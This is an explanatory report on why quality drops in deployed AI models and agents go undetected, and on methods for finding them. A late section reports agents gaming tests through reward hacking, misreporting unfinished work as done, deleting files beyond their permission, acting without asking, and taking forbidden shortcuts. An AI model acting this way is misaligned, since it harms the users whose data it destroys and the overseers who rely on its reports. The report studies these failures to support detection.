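The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

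### Three bugs at once

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

The first began on August 5, when software started sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and the share began to rise. It peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so one person could get a series of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

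The second bug began on August 25. It put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of some English answers and caused obvious syntax errors in code.

The third bug came from new code for choosing each word of an answer, which Anthropic released at about the same time. The code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The fault occasionally removed the most probable next word from the options. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Its engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding the compiler fault. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behavior changed depending on whether debugging tools were running.

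Anthropic found part of the problem fairly quickly. The developer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an early notice that Opus 4.1 gave poorer answers for 56.5 hours. The poorer answers ended on August 28, after Anthropic reversed a software update for that model. The dates match those of the stray characters, which continued to appear in Sonnet 4's answers until September 2. Willison also says that complaints about declining models are often unfounded, which helps explain why a developer might hesitate to act on them.

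### How a fault disappears in the noise

Anthropic was already running benchmarks and spot checks, and releasing changes to small "canary" groups first. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model normally gets 80% of them right. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation in the score, is:

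√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

Suppose a model normally scores 80% on a test, and a fault makes 0.8% of its answers wrong. A fifth of those would have been wrong anyway, so the score falls by 0.8% × 0.80, or about 0.6 points, to 79.4%. Without a fault, the score would usually land between 77.5% and 82.5%, so a result of 79.4% gives nobody a reason to investigate.

Comparing a run from before the fault with one from after it doesn't solve the problem, because both scores vary by chance. If the two runs use different questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. The team would need about 62,000 questions in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting the fault at the usual 5% significance level.

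By the same arithmetic, a fault that ruined 16% of answers would lower the score by almost 13 points, which would be easy to notice. But to catch it, the test would have to run during that hour and send its questions by the same route as customers' requests. The example also assumes that every affected answer is ruined. Anthropic doesn't report how much worse the misrouted answers were, and if many were only slightly worse, the fault would have been even harder to detect.

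Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes also hid the faults. If a coding agent writes a line with a syntax error, it can read the resulting error message and correct the line. A test that scores only the finished program records a success, even though a user would have had to wait for the extra steps and perhaps pay for them.

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The limits protect customers, but they often kept engineers from seeing the conversations behind complaints, which they needed to reproduce the bugs.

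The complaints were confusing because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. When negative reports jumped on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine server change, which nobody had expected to affect the quality of the answers.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Six months later, Anthropic had a similar problem in Claude Code. Users complained for weeks, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, again identifies three causes. This time the faults were in the product built around the model, and businesses that used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

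On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code did before answering, because some users had been waiting so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but it misjudged how much users would mind the drop in quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* counts this among three problems that internal tests failed to catch, although the tests had detected it. Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7.

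The second change, on March 26, was meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

The bug got past several human and automated code reviews. It also got past unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, and end-to-end tests, which check the whole. Staff who used the product didn't notice it either. Ordinary tests don't include the hour-long pause that triggered the bug, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April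 10.

Anthropic calls this a corner case, but it wasn't rare for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he spent more time in "stale" sessions than in new ones. Test designers could easily treat a heavy user's daily habit as an exception.

The third change was a line in the system prompt that, from April 16, limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20, although InfoQ reports that one Reddit user found the instructions in the prompt afterward.

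Even a drop of that size can be hard to distinguish from chance. If it means three points on the 1,000-question test, two runs with different questions would differ by at least that much about one time in ten when nothing was wrong. A team that runs many evaluations will also see some scores fall by chance. Anthropic had better evidence than a single low score, since two models' scores fell on the same test.

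### Who noticed, and how long did the fixes take?

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Time | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | April 28–29, 2025 | 4–5 days | Early usage and user feedback |
| Claude: misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 days | User reports, which led to an investigation |
| Claude: stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 8 days | The same investigation |
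| Claude: compiler fault | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5) and September 12 (Opus 3), 2025 | About 10 and 18 days | The same investigation, then user reports about Opus 3 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 days | User feedback |
| Claude Code: cleared reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 days | User reports |
| Claude Code: word limits | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 days | A broader evaluation during an investigation |

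These times end at the main fix. Anthropic finished correcting the routing on all its own platforms and Google's on September 16, and on Amazon's service later.

The word limits are the only fault in the table that an evaluation clearly exposed, and engineers ran that evaluation because users were already complaining. In the GPT-4o case, people inside OpenAI had sensed a problem before the release, and the company needed a way to act on their unease. Anthropic instead had to find the cause of a problem that its staff couldn't reproduce.

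Customers sometimes had better evidence than the developer because they can read all of their own sessions, which Anthropic's engineers can't. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had begun to edit code more often without reading it first. The symptoms she reported fit the causes Anthropic found, though its post-mortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

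### Tests that can find a small fault

The simplest improvement is a paired comparison, in which the old and new versions answer the same questions and the team looks only at questions where the results differ. This removes the noise from hard questions, because they are hard for both versions. Some results will still change by chance. If 10% do, the team needs about 20,000 questions, instead of 62,000, to detect the 0.6-point drop. If only 2% do, about 5,000 are enough.

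A test for one specific symptom can be much smaller. Models that are working properly almost never put Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, so a short program that looks for them will raise few false alarms. A bug that affected 0.8% of answers would appear about eight times in 1,000. Anthropic added a check of this kind after the 2025 bugs. Such checks are easy to run on every release, but they only catch symptoms that someone has thought to look for, and OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy.

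Developers can also test each part of the system separately. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, where accuracy is 70% instead of 80%. The overall score falls by only 0.08 points, which no practical test would detect. But if engineers send 1,000 questions directly to those servers and another 1,000 to the normal ones, they will see a gap of about ten points.

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated increasing complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the company's own usage and main product metrics had given no immediate sign of a problem. Engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them. They also tested successive versions of Codex on the live servers. They found several small causes rather than a single large one, including a bug that made the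 model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Continuous tests on live servers are useful when a fault begins or grows without a new release. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests at first, and became serious weeks later because of a routine change. A fixed set of questions, sent every hour by the same route as customers' requests, could have revealed the increase on the day it happened, though probably not the original error.

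In a gradual rollout, a developer gives a change to a small share of users and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm and makes the cause of a problem easier to identify, because users with and without the change use the product on the same days and otherwise differ little. Suppose a product handles a million requests a day, software can score every answer, and 1% of users get a new version with a fault that lowers the share of good answers from 80% to 79.4%. After one day, the drop is about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. After a week, with 70,000 answers from the new version, it is more than four standard errors. These figures assume that the bad answers are spread evenly across users. If they are concentrated among a few users, as with Anthropic's routing error, the comparison needs more time.

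The waiting time is called a soak period, and it matters most for faults that take a while to appear. Claude Code's reasoning bug appeared only after a user left a session for over an hour and then returned. A company that checked its small group for 30 minutes before releasing the change to everyone could not have seen it.

Longer trials don't help if the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI had already tried its GPT-4o update on a small group of users in an A/B test, and a longer trial with the same ratings might only have made the company more confident in the update.

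### Would the 2025 remedies have caught the 2026 faults?

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its live servers, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising users' privacy. These measures suited server faults, but they would probably have missed most of what went wrong in Claude Code.

The servers were working normally in March 2026, so a test that sent questions directly to the model would have gotten normal answers. To find the reasoning bug, a test had to use Claude Code itself, leave a session idle for an hour, and then continue for several turns. More sensitive evaluations could have caught the effect of the word limits if Anthropic had run them with the new system prompt. It evidently had a suitable evaluation by April 20, but hadn't used it before the release. Anthropic needed to make a better decision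 about the lower reasoning setting, since its tests had already shown the drop in quality.

The tools for investigating complaints should have helped with all three, but when Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, it again had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback.

Anthropic's 2026 promises fit the newer faults more closely. It said more staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the system prompt, and to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the product less capable. Anthropic also had its AI code reviewer recheck the change that contained the reasoning bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't, so Anthropic is giving the reviewer access to more code.

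OpenAI had moved all its employees to the public setup of Codex during the October 2025 investigation, six months before Anthropic made its promise. That step can only reveal faults that occur on employees' own machines. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer Fitch, describes a fault that OpenAI shipped on October 1, 2025, and that remained after the investigation. Codex was removing settings that some programs needed to find fast math libraries, so those programs silently used slower ones. This did not make answers wrong, but in Fitch's test a calculation took 11 times as long. The fault affected only certain setups, and the faulty code ran before any logging began. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after shipping the fault.

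After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even if the metrics looked good. It also promised a test for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, and in some cases an early trial with volunteers. But a sycophancy test does little to catch other faults. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains one such fault, its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. No evaluation score had dropped sharply, but users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of the creatures suggested counting them.

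OpenAI didn't consider the number alarming and found the cause only after the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The reward signal for that personality had favored answers with creature words, and the habit had spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested that model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. Hands-on testing caught the problem this time, perhaps because the testers already knew about it.

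In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports of a more serious fault, in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that this happened mostly when users had given the agent full access without protections. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model would delete the user's home folder by mistake.

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest sign that it now lets a model's behavior block a launch. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that internal tests had found two regressions from the previous model: GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This time the tests measured the right behavior and OpenAI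 acted on the results, whereas in early 2025 it had used its tests of deception more to track progress than to block a launch directly. The 2025 promise may not be the reason for the change, since agents that act without permission had become a much bigger worry by 2026.

OpenAI also seems to be using more evidence from real use in its release tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test for hallucinations in cases that users had flagged, and an attempt to forecast misbehavior by simulating the model's use on the company's internal Codex traffic.

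### Few companies publish what went wrong

Detailed accounts of quality drops are hard to find from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic, and even these two don't always write them. In May 2026, users complained that GPT-5.5 had gotten worse in Codex. According to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Sottiaux announced on X that the team had fixed two issues affecting roughly the previous 48 hours, but he didn't identify either one. No formal post-mortem followed. The status entries collected in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) show that OpenAI applied a remedy about eight hours after it publicly acknowledged the reports, but they don't include a cause.

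Companies can report outages in more detail than drops in quality. When some users had trouble reaching ChatGPT for a total of about 85 minutes on July 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the exact times, the affected services and the cause, an incompatible configuration update. An outage has a clear beginning and end, but a company may never determine when its model's answers got worse or how many people received a bad one.

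A business that depends on a hosted model can't count on its supplier to report a drop in quality. If the business reruns the same few hundred questions every day, with its own prompt and documents unchanged, it has a reasonable chance of noticing a large drop. It would still miss a fault that affects 0.8% of answers.

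## Which errors stay hidden, and for how long?

The faults at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted from four days to more than a month, even with many users to complain about them. Faults in a system with a single user have fewer chances of being noticed. The most detailed record of such a system comes from Wei Wu, the independent researcher who later built the automatic observer for the same personal assistant. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures between April 9 and June 2, 2026. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of them.

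### One assistant, 22 silent failures

The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, uses language models from eight providers, and sends answers and digests through chat apps. Wu protects it with 4,286 automated tests and 827 rule checks, which look for known problems in the code and the live setup. They all kept passing during most of the incidents.

That is partly because Wu included only failures that reached live use while every automatic indicator looked normal, which ruled out any failure that a test caught. The large share that people caught is more informative. A person noticed, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Wu began to spend half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, with no programming allowed, and this kept finding more than the automated checks did.

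Wu calls the 70% figure qualitative, so it is more an impression than a count. It also seems to conflict with Wu's later finding that 16 of 24 incidents left no trace in the text the user received. Both can be right if the user often noticed something other than the text, such as a missing message.

Wu sorts the failures into five classes by how each one escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
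|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or platform | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A standard Mac text tool stopped at an invalid character, which disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | The software looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without a filter for five days |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of detail | 5 | An alert read "502: Bad Gateway", but the real cause was a used-up free quota |
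| Fabrication | 4 | An error message became a report about a crisis |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished and tested daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The tests missed the wrong file locations because they were based on the same assumption as the code. The original message explained the quota problem clearly, but it passed through three programs, and each removed part of the explanation.

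Simple coding bugs didn't last long, since a test or the next run exposed them. The error that stayed hidden longest, for 60 days, affected backups to an external drive. macOS was blocking scheduled programs from accessing the drive, and Wu ruled out six other explanations over several weeks before discovering this. macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that Wu's process recorded as normal. A diagnostic tool therefore has to distinguish denied access from a search that found nothing.

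The 13-hour failure began when the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, a reserved filename. Any text in that file makes the assistant answer with a short code when nothing needs attention, and another program removes that code from outgoing messages. Each program was working as designed, but the user got no replies during that time.

### A platform crisis that never happened

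Wu considers fabrication the most dangerous class, because the user receives a convincing false report instead of an error or nothing at all. The clearest case came from a nightly job that looks for connections across about 290 notes:

1. Text collected from the web contained a malformed character, which cut short a request to a language model. The server rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
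2. The job wrote its error messages to the same channel as its results, so the software stored the message as if it were a finding from the notes.
3. A second request asked a model to connect the stored findings. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a site where developers share AI models.
4. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

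Wu made several repairs, the most important of which was a short instruction that sent error messages to a separate channel. Removing only the malformed character would have left the original channel open to the next error. According to Wu, whenever a failure came back, the earlier fix had addressed its immediate trigger but neither the design flaw that let it spread nor the gap that kept it hidden.

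Other agents also invent data when something goes wrong. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' prompts, describes agents that encountered an error and continued with phrases such as "Let's assume the file contains...". It also reports more than 70 cases where agents misused a tool even though the error message listed the valid options.

It is hard to know how common fabrication is among failures. It accounts for 4 of Wu's 22 incidents, and one of those came from an ordinary script, not a model. ChatSee, a vendor, puts hallucinations at under 10% of 10,000 incidents, but its incidents come from mixed sources. Even a low share wouldn't show that hallucinations are rare, because a convincing one is less likely than a crash to be recorded.

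### Why the rules stopped repeats but not new failures

Partway through the study, Wu audited the first 15 incidents with help from Anthropic's Claude, which also helps run the system. The rule checks in place before each incident could not have fully caught any of them and would have given partial warning of two. The checks added afterward would at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 cases (87%).

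Like the later observer's fixed rules, these checks can catch only the kinds of problem somebody has already thought of. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had written a rule for the kind of problem that occurred. A rule the shop wrote after the complaint about the sale boots would not catch a wrong answer about gift cards.

The 0% is weaker evidence against the rules than it seems, because the record includes only silent failures. It leaves out any failure that an earlier check caught, so the audit can't show how many failures the rules prevented. The 87% has a different weakness, because the people and software that wrote the new checks also judged them.

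Deliberately breaking the system is a better test. Wu did this in 16 ways, ten copied from known incidents and six aimed at suspected weak points. The checks caught all 16, but only after Wu had added more checks in response to the first attempt. When a new check failed to flag a planted violation, Wu also discovered that 67 of the checks had been running empty code for months, so they could never fail.

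A rule also has to cover more than the place where the problem first appeared. Wu repaired a missing line in one script, and two days later an automated tool caused the same fault in eight others. Wu reports that no problem recurred once an automatic scan checked the whole codebase for it, though the follow-up lasted only a few weeks.

### How much can one assistant show?

Wu's figures describe one system on one computer with one human operator. Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves, with no independent check. Claude also helped write the investigations and drafted the paper. The code and the investigations are public, so outsiders can at least verify the counts.

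The study leaves out failures that nobody had found by the time it ended, so 60 days is the longest that any discovered failure stayed hidden, and undiscovered ones may have lasted longer. The assistant had also been running only since early March, so no failure in the record could have lasted much more than three months. Failures in a system that has been live for two years could have stayed hidden for longer.

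The 70% figure probably depends on who was reading. Wu built the assistant, knew what each digest should contain, and looked for faults every week. The shop's customers would find it much harder to notice an error.

### Loud and silent failures elsewhere

In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh classify three of their five failures as loud and two as silent. That ratio is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because three of the five come from public bug reports, and engineers mostly report problems that set off an alarm. Pandey and Singh also looked for reports of models themselves getting worse, but found none with good enough evidence to include.

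Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tries to measure more broadly what share of failures are silent. Evaluation blindness means that a system is failing but all its measurements look the same as when it works. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company post-mortems and similar sources, and classified 19 (53%) as silent. In those cases no alert went off, and people learned of the problem from an audit, a review or a complaint.

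The median time to detection ranged from two hours for infrastructure failures to 30 days for failures of the evaluation system itself. The order is plausible, because a crashed server is easier to notice than a bad metric, but the times themselves are less reliable. Bajaj defines silent failures as ones that people discover after weeks or months, and counts 62% of safety and compliance incidents as silent, yet gives that class a median of three days. If more than half the incidents took weeks or months to discover, the median can't be three days. The collection also draws on the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software from 1999, not an AI model.

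Mukund Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), which Bajaj cites, describes seven ways automated decision systems fail while their usual metrics look healthy. Mukund Pandey was also the second reader of Bajaj's incidents, and is not the Pandey of *Failure Atlas*.

| Failure | Example | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| An early mistake spreads | The system matched a client to a similar record, and later steps used the wrong profile | Odd patterns in later decisions, after several days |
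| A tool returns incomplete data | A profile service timed out, so the software used old or default values | Comparing the tool's delays with changes in decisions |
| Outputs become repetitive | A recommender kept showing the same kind of content | An audit of variety, after one to two weeks |
| Different routes give different answers | The same access request got one decision on a website and another through a programming interface | Sending matched requests by both routes |
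| The explanation is wrong | The system flagged the right cases but gave geography as the reason | Changing the geography barely changed the result |
| A busy system takes shortcuts | Under heavy load, the software skipped some of the data | Comparing delays with the quality of decisions |
| The system pursues the wrong target | Clicks rose while the content became less useful | Falling user retention, after several weeks |

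Pandey judges that standard metrics miss four of these entirely and catch the other three only partly or late. The examples are useful as warnings, but Pandey gives no measurements from the real systems, and several are recommendation or scoring systems that need not use a language model.

Pandey's experiments are weak evidence. In one, accuracy stayed at 0.86 to 0.88 while the variety of outputs collapsed, but Pandey generated the data and held accuracy steady on purpose. The result shows only that such a failure is possible, though Bajaj presents it as empirical data. One of Pandey's proposed alarms, a measure of how evenly outputs are spread, also returned to a healthy level in the fourth week, even though the outputs still covered only 8 of the original 20 categories.

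### Where errors are likely to hide

These records aren't enough to estimate how long errors generally last, but they suggest where a business should look for them. Finding errors in most of those places requires a check that ordinary monitoring doesn't include.

Customers often don't object to a bad answer, but a program that receives a model's output will never flag one unless somebody has written a rule for it. *Failure Atlas* describes a silent failure in which software that passed on a model's tool calls gave several of them the same index number. The receiving program joined their contents into one broken string and saved it in the conversation's history. An error appeared only on the next turn, and it led engineers to investigate the network.

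If the shop's refund software acts on the chatbot's summary, a separate program should first reject malformed input and compare the order number and amount with the original order. It should also receive the confidence scores of the earlier steps. In one of Pandey's simulations, the first of five steps had a confidence of 0.31 and the later steps averaged 0.875. The overall average of 0.76 looks acceptable, but if the first step identifies the customer and its confidence score is accurate, there is a 69% chance that the later steps concern the wrong person.

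**Connections between components.** Wu observes that none of the failed parts was complicated and that the trouble lay in how they fit together. Testing each part separately can't find such a fault, so the shop needs regular test questions that follow a customer's whole route, like those that could have revealed Anthropic's growing routing error. If customers can also ask by email, each test question should go through both routes, and the answers should match. The shop should also occasionally break something on purpose to confirm that the alarm works.

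**Omissions.** The shop's grader can check for a missing handling fee because its criteria list what an answer should contain. Scheduled work needs a list too, because a job that never starts leaves no log to search. Wu's software now compares the list of jobs that should exist with those on the schedule. The shop could do the same for its daily reports and send an alert when one doesn't arrive.

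An overall error rate can hide a serious problem with **rare cases**. Suppose 50 of the shop's 10,000 daily questions concern gift cards, and the chatbot gets 30 of them wrong. Those mistakes add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate, and a random sample of 100 answers has about a 26% chance of including even one of them. If a reviewer instead reads 20 answers about gift cards, about 12 will be wrong. The shop can find such problems by sampling each kind of question separately, including the unusual ones. It still needs the general sample for kinds of questions that nobody has thought to separate.

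The insurance team that Pan and colleagues interviewed learned of its agent's mistakes only through their consequences. If a similar agent wrongly approved four claims a day and the losses took 90 days to appear, it would have approved about 360 bad claims by then. Wrong refusals may stay hidden even longer, because the insurer learns of them only if the customer appeals.

While the insurer waits for outcomes, experts can re-decide a random sample of new claims within a few days, without seeing what the agent decided. The sample should include both refusals and approvals. The insurer should also keep each trace until the outcome is known, so it can find out why a decision went wrong and whether the experts' early judgments were right.

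### Agents that report success on unfinished work

An agent's own report can hide an error if it describes the work as done. This happened in one of Wu's fabrication cases, although no model invented anything. When a weekly review job couldn't reach its model, a simple script filled the review with leftover headings, and the status file still recorded that a model had written it. The review looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

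Language models can also cheat by satisfying a test or the literal request without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further results, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

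The choice of model matters, since the highest of these rates is almost 80 times the lowest. But the test covers several kinds of cheating, not only false reports of success, and agents may have more or fewer chances to cheat on a company's own tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. A check of free disk space would have counted the task as a success.

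Passing a test is weak evidence that the work is finished if the agent can see the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A company that runs agents in teams should therefore keep some tests hidden, and probably keep rejected work out of the agents' shared record.

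Asking the agent afterward isn't much better. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took forbidden shortcuts in security tests. When the testers asked about the shortcuts, the models called their behavior wrong less than half the time. AISI, the government institute that ran the tests, uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive, but warns that the behavior could mislead users when success is hard to verify.

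Users catch some of these cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A model labeled 87 of them as faked metrics and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't include cases in which the user believed the agent, so the low counts don't show that such cases are rare.

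One way to find hidden cheating is to plant shortcuts in an agent's tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds them to a standard set of coding and command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on human reviewers or model graders, both of which can miss cheating. A company could do the same with a few practice tasks before trusting an agent with real ones, though it would learn only about the kinds of shortcut it had planted.

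For live work, the most useful check reads the result from a system the agent can't change. If the shop's refund agent reports that it has paid a customer, software can look for the payment in the bank's records before the customer gets a confirmation. Catching the deleted file requires a wider check, which compares everything the agent changed with what it had permission to change.

Some work leaves no such record. If an agent reports that it has reviewed 40 supplier contracts and found no problems, the trace can show whether it opened all 40, and the report is false if it didn't. Even if it did, somebody still has to read a few of the contracts to find out whether the agent missed anything.

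## How far does practice lag behind research?

When businesses describe their own work, they seldom mention some of the error-detection methods that researchers have developed. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question several times. Probes check a model's internal activity for signs of error. Conformal methods set a threshold that limits the share of errors that get through. Some businesses may use these methods without saying so. The methods also perform unevenly on new material, so a company that doesn't use them isn't necessarily behind.

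### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues brought semantic entropy to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. To calculate it, software collects several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a version that groups two answers if an entailment model classifies each as following from the other. "You have 30 days" and "Returns close after 30 days" would form one group.

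If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the formula adds up *p* ln *p* over all the groups and reverses the sign:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose software asks the shop's chatbot ten times how long customers have to return boots. Six answers give 30 days, three give 60 and one gives 14:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers give the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats, and ten matching answers give 0. If the chatbot is reading the outdated help page, it will probably answer "60 days" every time, so the entropy will be 0 even though all ten answers are wrong.

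Models can also be highly confident in a false answer when no bad document is involved. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes an agent that looks up facts only when its entropy is high. Its entropy was low on common misconceptions, such as a popular but incorrect quotation, so it skipped the search that might have corrected them.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how well detectors find such errors. Two open models answered factual questions from memory, and the researchers reworded each question to see whether any version produced the right answer. When the prompt invited the models to admit doubt, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50% of the persistent errors, meaning confident errors that no rewording corrected, and 36% of the errors that some rewording did correct. Miss rates varied widely between detectors, and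 persistent errors were only about 4% of wrong answers in that setting. Without the invitation, persistent errors were much more common, and the detectors missed about a third of both kinds.

Most tests of these methods report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested semantic entropy on three sets of general-knowledge questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy's average AUROC was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Mistral 7B. Simple rules based on answer length often did about as well.

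The results were weaker across a wider range of tasks. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four small open models. With five samples per question, semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.76, depending on the task and model. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own wording, needs only one answer, but it scored higher than semantic entropy for all four models on both question answering and answers from retrieved documents.

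Repeated sampling may work particularly poorly for retrieval, since a model that misreads a passage once may well misread it the same way again. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that detectors using extra runs of a model to judge outputs did little better than chance on RAGTruth, a dataset also used to test grounding checks.

### Probes

As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word, at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that turns such a list into a probability of error. Researchers train it on answers that people or another model have already marked as right or wrong. The simplest kind uses this formula:

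probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the list of numbers from the model, *w* is a matching list of weights that the probe learns, and *b* is a constant.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding small trained components to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. The simple probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses numbers the model already produces.

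Claude Sonnet 4 produced the labels for that test using web search, and they were imperfect. A person reviewed a sample of 50 labels and agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

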